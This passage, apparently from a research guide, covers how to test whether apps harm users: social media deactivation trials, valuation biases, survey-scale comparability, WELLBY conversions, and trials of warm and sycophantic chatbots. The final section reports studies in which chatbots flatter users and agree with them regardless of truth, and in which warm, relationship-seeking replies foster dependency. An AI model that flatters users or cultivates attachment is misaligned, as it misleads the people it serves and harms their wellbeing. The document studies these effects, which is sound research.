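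| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average price for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average price when others have an offer to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Average price for everyone leaving | −$24 | −$6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

A negative price means that students would pay to have the platform gone. The price for leaving alone is the value of the platform's existence minus the value of being a non-user among users. For TikTok, $55 = −$24 − (−$79), so exclusion costs the average student $79. She keeps using an app that leaves her $24 worse off than if it did not exist, because leaving alone would be worse. The same calculation for Instagram gives an exclusion cost of $53. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, and it can arise without poor self-control or any mistake by users.

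People without accounts gave similar answers. In a 2023 draft, non-users would pay an average of $67 for others to leave TikTok and $39 for others to leave Instagram. The draft's figures for users differ slightly from the later ones. The Instagram figure for non-users is weak evidence because the later manuscript counts only 25 of them in that sample.

To check whether the students simply disliked technology companies or enjoyed the thought of their classmates getting paid, the researchers asked the same questions about navigation apps such as Google Maps. The average price for everyone leaving was lower than the price for leaving alone, but it stayed well above zero, so the procedure alone does not produce negative prices. Students also doubted that the Instagram deactivation would go ahead, putting the chance at about 45 per cent on average. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform's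 existence even less.

Selection is a bigger problem. Only 57 per cent of active TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part, and some of the rest refused because they did not want to be without the app while their friends had it. The researchers asked both groups of Instagram users, hypothetically, whether they would prefer a world without the platform. Of those willing to take part, 57 per cent said yes, compared with 39 per cent of those who refused. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47 per cent of active users, just short of a majority.

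Bursztyn and colleagues argue that their results reconcile the high prices people put on social media with its harm to well-being. The results fit the evidence from Facebook's arrival at American colleges, where whole campuses joined and students' mental health got slightly worse. They fit the 2018 Facebook trial less well, because participants left while most of their friends stayed. If being excluded was as bad as the prices suggest, those participants should have felt worse. Perhaps exclusion bothered them less than they had expected, or it deprived them of things that well-being scores don't measure. In either case, other people's use would be only part of the explanation for the prices.

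In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2026) surveyed 19,923 American users of four platforms to measure how much of a platform's value comes from the particular people a user knows there. The average payment users required to leave a platform for a month ranged from $78 for X to $101 for Facebook. Direct connections accounted for 8.1 per cent of the value of X (about $6) and 23.7 per cent of the value of Facebook (about $24). Users most valued connections to people they live with, and placed far less value on connections to people they never meet in person.

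These shares are rough because they come from regressions that explained little of the variation between people. But they are similar in size to the fall in the students' prices when others also had an offer to leave, which was 29 per cent for TikTok and 21 per cent for Instagram. Most of the price seems to come from something other than having one's friends on the platform. Still, neither the shares nor the fall in prices measures the full effect of being left out, which appeared only when students could make everyone leave at once.

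Other people's use can also make self-control problems worse. Allcott and colleagues point out in their policy brief that if one person's overuse draws her friends back to the app, their habits grow too, so the harm users do to each other increases the harm they do to their future selves.

A tester can check for a trap by randomising groups as well as individuals. For example, she could ask everyone in some dance classes to leave the app and only a few members in others. If other people's use explains the disagreement, members should put a much lower price on the app when the whole class leaves, and their well-being should improve more. Randomising whole classes requires a larger sample because classmates' answers tend to be similar. With classes of 20 and a correlation of 0.05 between members' answers, she would need 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many people as in a trial that randomises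 individuals.

### Wanting more than to feel good

People can knowingly choose something that will make them less happy. Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, tested how often this happens. They gave people pairs of hypothetical options and asked which they would choose and which would give them higher well-being. In one pair, the first job paid $80,000 a year and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and the second paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and allowed only six.

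In 83 per cent of cases, people said they would choose the option they predicted would give them greater well-being. Other effects they expected, such as those on their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status, helped to explain their choices even after the researchers accounted for predicted well-being. Each person predicted their choice and their well-being from the same beliefs, so wrong predictions can't explain why the two answers differed. But the choices were hypothetical, and people may describe themselves as more high-minded, or more practical, than they are when making real choices.

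Knowledge of the news is a good candidate for such a benefit. In the 2018 Facebook trial, people who left the platform knew slightly less about the news in the weeks around a national election. Being informed may not make people feel better, and can easily make them feel worse, but many people still want it. They could accept that a month offline would be pleasant and still want payment for missing the news.

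Suppose Marta values keeping up with the news at $50 a month and running her dance class's page at $90, and would pay $40 a month for the calmer mood she has without the app. She would then need $50 + $90 − $40 = $100 a month to give up the app. Both this valuation and her report of feeling better without the app are accurate. A tester who looked only at her mood would miss the $140 a month in value she gets from the news and the class page.

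The question from the 2012 study is easy to add to a trial. Before the break, the tester asks participants whether they expect to feel better or worse without the product, and how much they would need to be paid to leave it. If someone correctly expects to feel better and still wants $100, a wrong prediction about her feelings doesn't explain the price. The tester can then ask what the money would make up for, or test a guess. For example, the tester could send a short daily news summary to a random half of the participants who are off Facebook, and see whether they ask for less money than the others to stay off for a second month. A difference of $20 would suggest that news accounted for at least that much of the price.

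A broader well-being measure might also close the gap between valuations and well-being. A question about purpose could capture what Marta misses about running the page, though any such scale is less likely to capture news knowledge.

### Prices that don't measure value

The way a tester asks for a price can also raise it. People who are unsure what a month without an app is worth tend to move their answer towards any number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. In the 2018 trial, offering people $102 for one month seems to have raised the prices they named for the next.

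Researchers can address this by randomly varying the number respondents see and checking whether their answers change with it. Bursztyn and colleagues drew each student's first offer at random from a range up to $200, and their results held after they corrected for the offer's influence. Aral and colleagues randomly set the top of their price list at $100, $150 or $200.

A simple calculation can correct for the starting offer. Suppose a tester starts half of her participants at $20 and the other half at $200, and the two groups ask for $70 and $110 on average. The starting offers differ by $180 and the answers by $40, so each extra dollar in the starting offer raises the answer by about 22 cents. If each answer is 22 per cent starting offer and 78 per cent true price, the true average is about $84 in both groups. This correction is rough, because it assumes that the starting offer pulls everyone's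 answer by the same proportion, but it is better than none.

The gap between what people would accept to give up an app and what they would pay to keep it is harder to correct. Sunstein's survey found a ratio of about 20 to 1 for Facebook. Some gap is normal, because people feel losses more keenly than gains, and because they can ask for any amount but can't pay more than they have. Neither reason justifies a ratio that large. A tester could measure the effect of the wording during a compulsory break. She could ask a random half of the participants what they would pay, out of their participation fee, to get the app back now, and ask the other half what they would accept to stay off it for the same period. If the first group would pay $5 and the second wants $90, much of the valuation depends on which question she asked.

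These faults affect the size of a price more than its sign. An anchored price of $100 that ought to be $60 still indicates that the user wants to keep the product, even though she reports feeling better without it. But a price list that stops at zero can hide a difference in sign, because it can't record how much someone would pay to get away from the app. Bursztyn and colleagues' first question had this limit, but only 8 per cent of TikTok users and 14 per cent of Instagram users needed no payment to leave, so it can't have mattered much.

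Hourly payments are a useful check on stated prices, since nobody has to name a price. In *Digital Addiction*, people offered $2.50 for each hour they gave up cut their use by 39 per cent. The median Facebook price of $100 for four weeks, at about an hour a day, comes to roughly $3.60 an hour. People presumably give up their least valuable hours first, so they would want somewhat more per hour to give up all of them. The samples and apps differ, but the comparison suggests that the median price was not wildly wrong. It does not test the prices of people who asked for more than $500.

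### Matching the result to the cause

A single trial could test all four explanations by combining a forecast of well-being, a second price after the break, random starting offers and some groups that leave together. The table applies only if the well-being scores are sound, which the tester has to check separately. If two of the telltale results appear together, both explanations probably apply, and the tester should report how much of the price each accounts for.

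| Explanation | Extra measurement | Telltale result | Standard it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit, poor self-control and wrong predictions | Forecasts of use and of well-being; demand for time limits; a second price after the break | People expected to feel worse and felt better; their price falls; those who wanted to cut back gain most | Reported well-being, or choices people make in advance and after experience |
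| Other people's use | Some whole groups leave together, others lose only a few members | The price falls sharply, or turns negative, when everyone leaves; well-being improves more in groups | The price for everyone leaving, and well-being in whole groups; the price for leaving alone overstates the benefit |
| Wanting things other than feeling good | A forecast of well-being beside the choice; a substitute for the suspected benefit | People correctly expect to feel better, still want the money, and ask for less once they have the substitute | Choice, or a well-being measure broad enough to include what they want |
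| Bad measurement of prices | Random starting offers; accepting and paying versions of the same question | The price moves with the starting offer or the wording, while well-being scores do not | Reported well-being, until the tester has a more reliable price |

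## Checking whether well-being scores can bear the conclusion

Marta's rating rose from 6 to 7 during her month offline. Economists call her own rule for turning how her life is going into a number her reporting function. If that rule distorts the change in her life, or if the month offline altered the rule, the extra point may misstate how much her life improved.

*The Comparability of Subjective Scales*, from the Happier Lives Institute, a research charity, compares survey scales to measuring sticks. A stick can be bent, so some of its units are longer than others. It can change length over time, and two people can have sticks of different lengths. Each fault can be partial, so its severity matters.

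### Why an average assumes equal steps

If Marta's well-being score rises from 3 to 4 during a trial while her friend's falls from 8 to 7, their average stays the same, and a tester would report no effect. But if the rise was a great relief to Marta and her friend barely noticed the drop, the two of them are better off overall. The average can't show this because it counts every step on the scale as the same amount of well-being.

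Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argued that this assumption can decide which of two groups comes out happier. Imagine a trial with 100 people in each group and three possible answers:

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average if scored 1, 2, 3 | Average if scored 0, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off the app | 20 | 50 | 30 | 2.10 | 1.90 |
| On the app | 10 | 75 | 15 | 2.05 | 1.95 |

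With the usual scores, people off the app are happier on average, but people on the app are happier if "not too happy" is further below "pretty happy" than those scores imply. Both scorings keep the answers in the same order, and since people only ticked a phrase, we can't tell from their answers which scoring is right.

The break moved 15 more people in every 100 into the top answer and 10 more into the bottom one. The difference between the groups' average scores is therefore 0.15 times the step from the middle answer to the top, minus 0.10 times the step from the bottom answer to the middle. It changes sign once the lower step is more than one and a half times the upper one. If the group off the app had instead split 10, 60 and 30 from bottom to top, it would have had no more people at the bottom than the other group and more at the top, and no rescoring that kept the answers in order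 could have given it the lower average.

Bond and Lang also object that, even then, each answer covers a range of feelings, so people who choose "very happy" in one group may be happier than those who choose it in the other. In a Purdue University news article (2019), Bond pointed out that studies of this kind cannot measure such differences.

Researchers often fill the gap by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Suppose that on this assumption people off the app have an average happiness of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1.1, while people on it have an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so the break seems to help. Replacing each person's happiness *x* with −*e*^(−*x*) keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the bottom of the scale. For a bell curve with average *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the new average is −*e*^(*σ*²/2 − *μ*), which is −1.657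 off the app and −1.649 on it, so the break now seems to hurt.

The rescaling can reverse the ranking because the two groups have different spreads. If the spreads were equal, the group with the higher average would stay ahead under any rescaling of this exponential form. Unequal spreads should be common in these trials, because a break that helps most people and harms a few widens the spread.

In their companion paper of results, also called *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. None held without extra assumptions about how happiness is distributed. One came from Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that randomly offered poor families help to move to better-off neighbourhoods. Whether the programme appeared to make people happier depended on whether happiness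 was assumed to follow a bell curve or a skewed, log-normal one. So neither random assignment nor assuming that everyone has the same reporting function removes the problem.

### How far people are from equal steps

The rescaling in the bell-curve example is extreme because it counts a rise from two standard deviations below average to one below about 20 times as much as a rise from one above to two above. A tester who thinks nobody uses a scale that way has a reason to dismiss the reversal, provided she can say how people ordinarily use scales. *A Happy Probability* (2024) similarly argues that researchers should ask how close scales come to having equal steps, not just whether the steps are equal.

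Kaiser and Oswald (2022) concede in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* that such numbers are "made-up". They followed tens of thousands of people in three countries over four decades, with about 700,000 observations. People who gave their job, partner or neighbourhood a lower score were more likely to leave it later. The relationship was roughly linear, so each step down the scale added a similar amount to the chance of leaving.

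This is good evidence that the scores carry information about feelings, but weaker evidence that the steps between scores are equal. People might put up with a lot and then leave suddenly, and a scale with unequal steps could hide that. However, the two distortions would have to cancel out for jobs, partners and neighbourhoods alike, which seems unlikely.

To study how people ordinarily use scales, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, built an index of how uneven a scale's steps are. It is 0 when all the steps are equal and 1 when a single step takes up the whole scale. The index is the standard deviation of the step sizes divided by the largest standard deviation possible. In the three-answer example, the result reverses when the lower step takes up 60 per cent of the scale and the upper one 40 per cent. The standard deviation is then 0.1 and its maximum is 0.5,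 so the index is 0.2.

A survey in April 2026 asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then place a slider for each number from 1 to 9 on a line from 0 to 10 so that the distances matched what they had meant. The sliders started in random positions, which by themselves would give an index of about 0.3. Among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average index was 0.174, and 36 per cent said they had intended equal steps. Few people scored above 0.5.

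Moving nine sliders is an odd task, so Kaiser and Lepinteur tried other methods. In one, people rated their height from 0 to 10 and then reported it in real units, which showed how much height each step covered. This put the unevenness of the steps at about 0.14 for height, and the same method gave 0.17 to 0.24 for weight. The other methods gave 0.12. The unevenness also seemed to differ from person to person with no common pattern, so some of it probably cancels out in a group average, and a range of 0.15 to 0.20 may overstate it in the sceptics' favour.

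The researchers then reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 papers on life satisfaction and happiness in leading economics journals. If they allowed any relabelling that kept the answers in order, they could reverse the sign of about 60 per cent of the estimates. If they allowed only relabellings within the range people seem to use, they could reverse about 25 per cent. Both figures count an estimate as reversible if even one permitted relabelling reverses it, so they do not measure the chance that a published result is wrong.

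Most of the estimates that relabelling could reverse were weak to begin with. Four-fifths of the estimates in the database are for control variables and were not printed in the papers, and an estimate near zero changes sign easily. Plausible relabellings reversed almost none of the results that mattered to a paper's conclusions and were significant at the 5 per cent level. Estimates from randomised trials, policy reforms and natural experiments were harder to reverse than estimates about people's personal characteristics.

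Relabelling can remove a result's statistical significance more easily than it can reverse its sign. About 85 per cent of results with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 lose significance under some plausible relabelling, while 95 per cent of those below 0.001 stay significant under any possible relabelling. The gain from leaving Instagram in 2020, with a p-value of 0.016 before correction, falls in the first group. The gain from leaving Facebook, at 0.002 after correction, should be less likely to lose significance.

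Kaiser and Lepinteur also respond to the objection about feelings within a category. When they measured life satisfaction both in whole numbers and on a continuous scale, the estimates were almost identical. They also found that results based on economists' survey measures of trust and attitudes to risk are easier to reverse than results based on well-being scores, so anyone who rejects well-being results for this reason would have to reject those results too.

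### What a tester can report

A tester should publish how many people in each group gave each answer, because averages alone don't show whether the result could reverse if the answers were numbered differently. She can then work out, for each point on the scale, the share of each group that answered at or below it. If the treated group's share is lower at every point below the top, no renumbering that keeps the answers in order can reverse the result. Otherwise, she should report how uneven the steps between answers would have to be to reverse it.

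For a scale from 0 to 10, Kaiser and Lepinteur's formula for the smallest index that reverses a result simplifies to:

Index = |difference in averages| / (30 × *s*)

Here *s* is the standard deviation, across the ten points from 0 to 9, of the gap between the two groups' shares. (The formula works as long as none of the steps it implies is negative. The researchers have published software for the other cases.)

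Suppose a trial raises average life satisfaction from 7.0 to 7.2. For every hundred people, the treated group has one more who answers 0 than the control group, five fewer who answer 4, and four more who answer 10. The share answering at or below each score is then one percentage point higher in the treated group for scores from 0 to 3 and four percentage points lower for scores from 4 to 9. The standard deviation of these ten differences, *s*, is 0.0245, so the index is 0.2 / (30 × 0.0245), or 0.27.

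This result would reverse only if each of the four lowest steps were more than six times as large as each of the others. The index is above the range people typically use, so the tester can reasonably keep her conclusion. She should still mention the one person in a hundred who ended up at 0, since someone who cares most about the worst-off may give that person more weight than they have in the average.

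She could also compare medians instead of averages. Relabelling does not change which group has the higher median, because the middle person stays in the middle. But on an 11-point scale, an effect of 0.1 SD will usually leave both medians at the same number. Comparing the share of each group that answers 8 or above is more sensitive and equally safe from relabelling, provided she chose the cut-off in advance. This comparison misses any change that doesn't cross the cut-off, so the trial will usually need more people than if she compared averages.

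### When people use the scale differently

Even if the steps on a well-being scale were equal, people's scores would not be comparable if one person's 7 meant the same as another's 5. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) measured such differences with calibration questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone, so people who answer differently are using the scale differently. They found large differences among about 3,350 online workers, and these were related to demographic characteristics. A gap between young and old users' scores could therefore reflect how each group uses the scale.

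Benjamin and colleagues describe each person's habits with two quantities, one for where she centres her answers and one for how widely she spreads them. In simple form:

Answer = shift + stretch × feeling

Random assignment removes the shift because generous raters are equally likely to end up in either group. Their generosity raises both averages by about the same amount, so it cancels out when the tester subtracts one average from the other.

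The stretch, or how widely a person spreads their answers across the scale, does not disappear, because it multiplies whatever the treatment does. Usually this changes only the size of the measured effect, but it can also reverse its sign. Suppose half the users have a stretch of 1.5 and lose 0.2 points of well-being from a break, while the other half have a stretch of 0.5 and gain 0.4. The true average effect is a gain of 0.1, but the measured effect is (1.5 × −0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4) / 2, a loss of 0.05. A reversal like this requires a strong link between how people answer and how they respond to the break. A tester can look for that link by estimating each person's stretch from calibration questions before the trial.

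Random assignment doesn't protect against a treatment that changes how people use the scale. Suppose Marta's feed shows her other people's best holidays, so she thinks of a 10 as a life like theirs. After a month offline, her idea of a 10 becomes more modest, and she rates the same life 7 instead of 6. Everyone in the treated group has also spent the month offline, so the shift no longer cancels out when the groups are compared. The relabelling tests can't detect it either, because they apply the same relabelling to both groups.

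Some people would reasonably count Marta's new standard as a benefit in itself, since she has stopped comparing her life with an edited version of other people's. But that is different from saying she feels better, and the tester should know which claim the data support. The problem of a changed standard is separate from expectation effects, and it becomes more serious when a system learns from the ratings.

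The tester can check whether people's use of the scale has changed by asking the same calibration questions before and after the trial. For example, she could ask everyone to rate the life satisfaction of a stranger from a short written description. If, relative to the control group, the treated group's ratings of themselves rise by 0.2 points and their ratings of the stranger rise by 0.15, most of the apparent gain is probably a change in how they use the scale, and subtracting leaves a gain of 0.05. This correction assumes that people judge strangers and themselves by the same standard, which may not be quite true, but a trial without any such question can't distinguish a real gain from a change in scale use.

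### Harms that people get used to

Someone who starts using an app that disturbs her sleep may be miserable for a few months and then feel much as she did before, which psychologists call adaptation. A tester who asks about her life satisfaction two years later will find little or no harm, even though she still sleeps badly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an app lowers its new users' life satisfaction by 0.5 points, and that the loss halves every six months. After two years the loss is 0.03 points, or 0.016 SD if the standard deviation is 2. A trial would need about 64,000 people in each group to detect an effect that small. Each user's total loss is equivalent to about 0.36 points for one year, and fifteen-sixteenths of it occurs in the first two years. A deactivation experiment that starts after that could therefore correctly find that the app does long-standing users no measurable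 harm now.

An ordinary life-satisfaction question does not distinguish between two forms of adaptation. The user's feelings may recover, or she may come to see tiredness as normal and give a 7 to a state she would once have rated 6. In the second case, only her reporting function has changed.

Benefits can fade in the same way. A gain measured over four weeks will overstate the gain over a year if people who leave a platform stop noticing how calm they are, and understate it if they first have to get over missing the platform. A trial of a single length can't show which is happening, so the tester should measure well-being several times during the break and again some months later. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal*, the British finance ministry's 2021 manual for officials, also recommends longer follow-up because people adapt.

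The Treasury also advises officials to measure observable conditions alongside feelings. For an app, these could include hours of sleep, time with friends and grades, which don't recover just because a person has stopped minding. New users are especially informative because they haven't had time to adapt. Whether a loss that nobody feels any longer should count against a product depends on the value judgement behind the test. If only feelings matter, a harm ends once people have fully adapted to it, although they did feel worse before then.

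### Converting a gain into money

Users state their valuations in dollars, and trials measure well-being in standard deviations. A tester can convert both to well-being-adjusted life years, or WELLBYs. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale, for one person, for one year. A half-point gain for one person over two years is one WELLBY, and so is a tenth-of-a-point gain for ten people over one year.

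The Treasury values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. According to *Measuring life satisfaction*, by the British housing charity HACT, the low figure comes from the value the government places on a year of good health, and the high one from estimates of how much income raises life satisfaction. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the main manual on judging public spending, still refers officials to the wellbeing guidance for the current value. In June 2026, an MP asked whether the Treasury planned to update that guidance. According to Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, cited the 2021 version and did not announce a new one.

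For effects that last less than a year, the Treasury scales the value down in proportion. Four weeks is one-thirteenth of a year, so one point of life satisfaction for four weeks is worth £1,000.

The 2018 Facebook experiment found a gain of 0.09 SD from four weeks off the platform. If the standard deviation of life satisfaction is 2 points:

0.09 × 2 = 0.18 points

0.18 × £1,000 = £180

At about $1.28 to the pound, the average rate in 2019, that is roughly $230. The converted score therefore implies that people who took the four-week break from Facebook gained about $230 each. The median user in the same study wanted $100 to leave for four weeks, which implies a loss of $100. These figures describe different groups, because everyone who took the break had asked for less than $102.

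The $230 depends on several choices, and the table changes one at a time.

| Assumption | Average gain in points | Value in pounds | Value in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case: 0.09 SD, SD of 2 points, four weeks, £13,000 | 0.18 | £180 | $230 |
| Treasury's low value, £10,000 | 0.18 | £138 | $177 |
| Treasury's high value, £16,000 | 0.18 | £222 | $284 |
| SD of 1.5 points | 0.135 | £135 | $173 |
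| SD of 2.5 points | 0.225 | £225 | $288 |
| Life satisfaction only, 0.12 SD | 0.24 | £240 | $307 |
| Effect from the 2020 Facebook experiment, 0.06 SD | 0.12 | £120 | $154 |
| Gain builds up evenly from zero during the break | 0.09 | £90 | $115 |
| Gain lasts for four weeks after the break | 0.18 | £360 | $461 |

Every row is above $100, but combining assumptions can give a lower figure. With an effect of 0.06 SD that builds up from zero, an SD of 1.5 and the Treasury's low value, the gain is worth about $44. With an effect of 0.12 SD, an SD of 2.5 and the high value, it is worth about $470.

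The Green Book recommends calculating a switching value, the value of an assumption at which the decision would change. Here, the gain is worth exactly $100 when the effect is 0.039 SD and the other base-case assumptions are unchanged. This effect is not far below the 0.06 SD found in 2020. A tester can compare the switching value with the uncertainty in her own estimate.

The life satisfaction row follows the Treasury's rules more closely than the base case does. The £13,000 applies only to life satisfaction, and the Treasury has no standard value for changes in mood or sense of purpose. The 0.09 SD is measured on an index that also includes happiness, depression and anxiety.

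The Treasury has most confidence in well-designed randomised trials, and less in estimates of how marginal changes, such as an extra trip to the cinema, affect life satisfaction. A month without Facebook is a bigger change than a trip to the cinema, but 0.18 points is still a small effect to multiply by such a large number. The Treasury also acknowledges that such studies assume the steps on the scale are equal and the same size for everybody, so the problems with the reporting function also affect the monetary estimates.

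Well-being scores are less reliable for putting a dollar value on an effect than for determining its sign. Kaiser and Lepinteur estimated from a survey of 1.2 million Americans that a typical person would need about $226,000 a year to make up for the loss of well-being from unemployment. When they allowed the steps on the scale to be plausibly uneven, the estimate ranged from $186,000 to $312,000. If the $230 conversion for Facebook moved by the same proportions, it would range from about $190 to $320.

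The dollar value of a gain in life satisfaction depends heavily on which estimate is used. The same survey implies that life satisfaction rises by about 0.4 points when the logarithm of household income rises by 1. A gain of 0.18 points would then match a 56 per cent rise in income. For a household on $54,000 a year, that is about $2,350 over four weeks, ten times the figure from the Treasury's value. However, the survey shows only a correlation between income and satisfaction, and the Treasury's value uses income estimates more cautiously.

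The income method may give such high figures partly because of how people answer life-satisfaction questions. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that some respondents use only a few focal numbers, such as 0, 5 and 10, and that people with less education are more likely to do so. He concludes that researchers have consistently underestimated how much income adds to life satisfaction. If he is right, each point of satisfaction is worth less money than they thought, and conversions based on the old estimates are too high.

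Even a perfect conversion need not match the price users name. The Treasury does not expect the two to agree unless people's choices aim only at their own well-being. In its example from a British water company, the well-being method put the loss from a flooded home at £42,172, and a survey of what customers would pay put it at £32,869. Both methods show a loss from the flood, but for Facebook the well-being method shows a gain where users' prices show a loss. No WELLBY value above zero can remove that difference, because it changes only the size of the gain.

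## Applying the test to AI chatbots and companions

Most trials so far took a social media product away from people, partly because outsiders can't easily change how a company ranks its posts. Chatbots are easier to experiment with because anyone can download an open language model, or pay a company for access to one, and change how it replies. Researchers can test the effect of different replies by giving people different versions of a chatbot, or test the effect of the chatbot itself by giving people access or taking it away. The two kinds of trial have had different results, and most of the effects are small.

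### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an activity gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler may want to play more while enjoying it less. If this happened to Marta with a chatbot, she might ask for more money to give it up in the fourth week than in the first, even though she enjoyed it less.

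Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Several of them worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Working with Meta's open model Llama 3.1, they used other AI models to write pairs of replies to the same messages, one warm and personal, the other cool and formal. They used these pairs to train a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activations while it produces a reply.

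Adding the vector gives warmer replies, with humour, simulated emotion and claims of personal experience, a style the researchers call relationship-seeking. Subtracting it gives colder ones. They used five settings (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1), where 0 leaves the model unchanged. They steered the model this way instead of giving it written instructions to be friendly because users can undo such instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, the steered model's relationship-seeking score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while the scores of models given written instructions fell by 3.9 to 4.5 points.

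In the main trial, 2,028 British adults, a sample matched to the census, signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the end. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British policy, and randomly decided whether the model had memory of earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people had one session and most answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

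After each conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how engaging and how likeable the model was. In the first session, they rated the warm versions (settings above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (settings below 0). By the twentieth session, the lead was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so people growing used to the cold versions narrowed the gap at least as much as people tiring of the warm ones. A company that compared the versions using single conversations, as companies commonly do in training, would have measured a lead more than twice as large as the one that remained after a month. Participants rated both kinds equally helpful.

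Wanting, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt that their conversations were over. Those with warm versions rated their sadness 6 points higher on average, and sadness rose by about 1.9 points a week in all groups, slightly faster with the warmer versions. By the end, people who had used warm versions also rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, after adjustment for their initial answers. A single session had no detectable effect on the wish for AI companionship a month later.

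These measures of wanting have limits. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model, so the answers don't show a steadily growing craving. The researchers also fixed the number and length of the conversations, so participants who wanted more conversation couldn't show it by using the model more.

In their one test of behaviour, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, then let them either say goodbye to the model or finish immediately for the same pay. Forty-four per cent said goodbye. The odds were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, although participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies. Overall, participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to warm versions than to cold ones, partly because people who had used the coldest version said goodbye unusually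 often.

### Four patterns of use

Kirk and colleagues tested whether liking and wanting diverged in individuals by estimating a trend in each person's ratings and grouping people by its direction. They measured liking by combining the ratings for "engaging" and "likeable", and wanting by the weekly sadness score.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% (growing engagement) | 13.8% (healthy satiation) |
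| Liking fell | 23.0% (signs of dependency) | 18.1% (loss of interest) |

The finding that 23.0 per cent of participants wanted the model more while liking it less is hard to interpret by itself. Wanting rose for 68.2 per cent of participants and liking fell for 41.1 per cent. If the two trends were unrelated, about 28 per cent (0.682 × 0.411) would show both by chance, which is more than the 23.0 per cent who did. The grouping also ignores the size of the changes, so it would include someone whose sadness rose by one point and whose liking fell by one point.

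The comparison between versions is better evidence because people were randomly assigned to them. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed the signs of dependency. This number needed to harm of 23 corresponds to a difference in risk of 1/23, or 4.3 percentage points. Together with the published odds ratio of 1.28, it implies that roughly 21 per cent of people with cold versions and 25 per cent of those with warm ones showed these signs.

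The p-value for this difference is 0.025, but it comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the direction the researchers predicted. A two-sided test would give about 0.05. The result is stronger when people who discussed personal matters with a warm version are compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one. Roughly 27 per cent of the first group showed the pattern, against 18 per cent of the second, which gives a number needed to harm of 11 (p = 0.002). Discussing personal matters with a warm version is also the closest to how people use companion apps. However, the pattern describes two trend lines over four weeks, not a diagnosis.

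### Whether warmth, flattery or voice makes people feel better

Kirk and colleagues asked people about depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the month, and combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. The warm chatbots did no better than the cold ones on either score. The difference was 0.00 SD for emotional health (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD for social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

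The interval for emotional health is narrow enough to exclude an effect as large as the 0.06 SD effect of leaving Facebook in 2020. The trial could have missed a modest gain in social health. Warm versions lifted people's mood after a conversation by 2.5 points more than cold ones did, but this benefit faded over the month.

The topic mattered slightly. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than people who discussed policy. Compared with the single-session group, those who discussed policy improved by 0.09 SD and those who discussed personal matters by only 0.01. This comparison is not randomised, and the published interval for the 0.09 gain, 0.08 to 0.25, can't be right because the estimate should sit near the middle. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took up time that people could have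 spent on something better.

The trial tests influence, since both groups used a chatbot and only its manner differed. But the researchers trained the vector to make replies warmer, not to increase use, so the connection to commercial products is indirect. Ratings and attachment peaked at a setting of 0.5. When the researchers scored replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, newer models were warmer on average, and the median model from 2025 matched a setting of 0.28. Commercial models may therefore be moving towards the style that people find most engaging, though the scores don't show why.

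Warmer versions of the model were also more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users whether or not they were right. The model's score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37 per cent at a setting of −1.5 to 89 per cent at 1.5, so the trial can't separate the effect of a friendly manner from the effect of agreement.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, came closer to isolating flattery. They gave several versions of GPT-4o the same instructions on tone and format, but one affirmed the user's views, one questioned them, and one stayed neutral. Because language models lean towards agreement, the researchers had the software rewrite the neutral version's replies to remove validating language. In the three-week study, they randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to one of these versions or to no AI.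 Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas. In many of these, the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

People felt better and more understood after conversations with the flattering version. But at the end of the three weeks, they were less satisfied with their real-life social contact than people with the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD). The two groups had spent about as much time with others and felt about as well understood by them. Their general mood did not differ.

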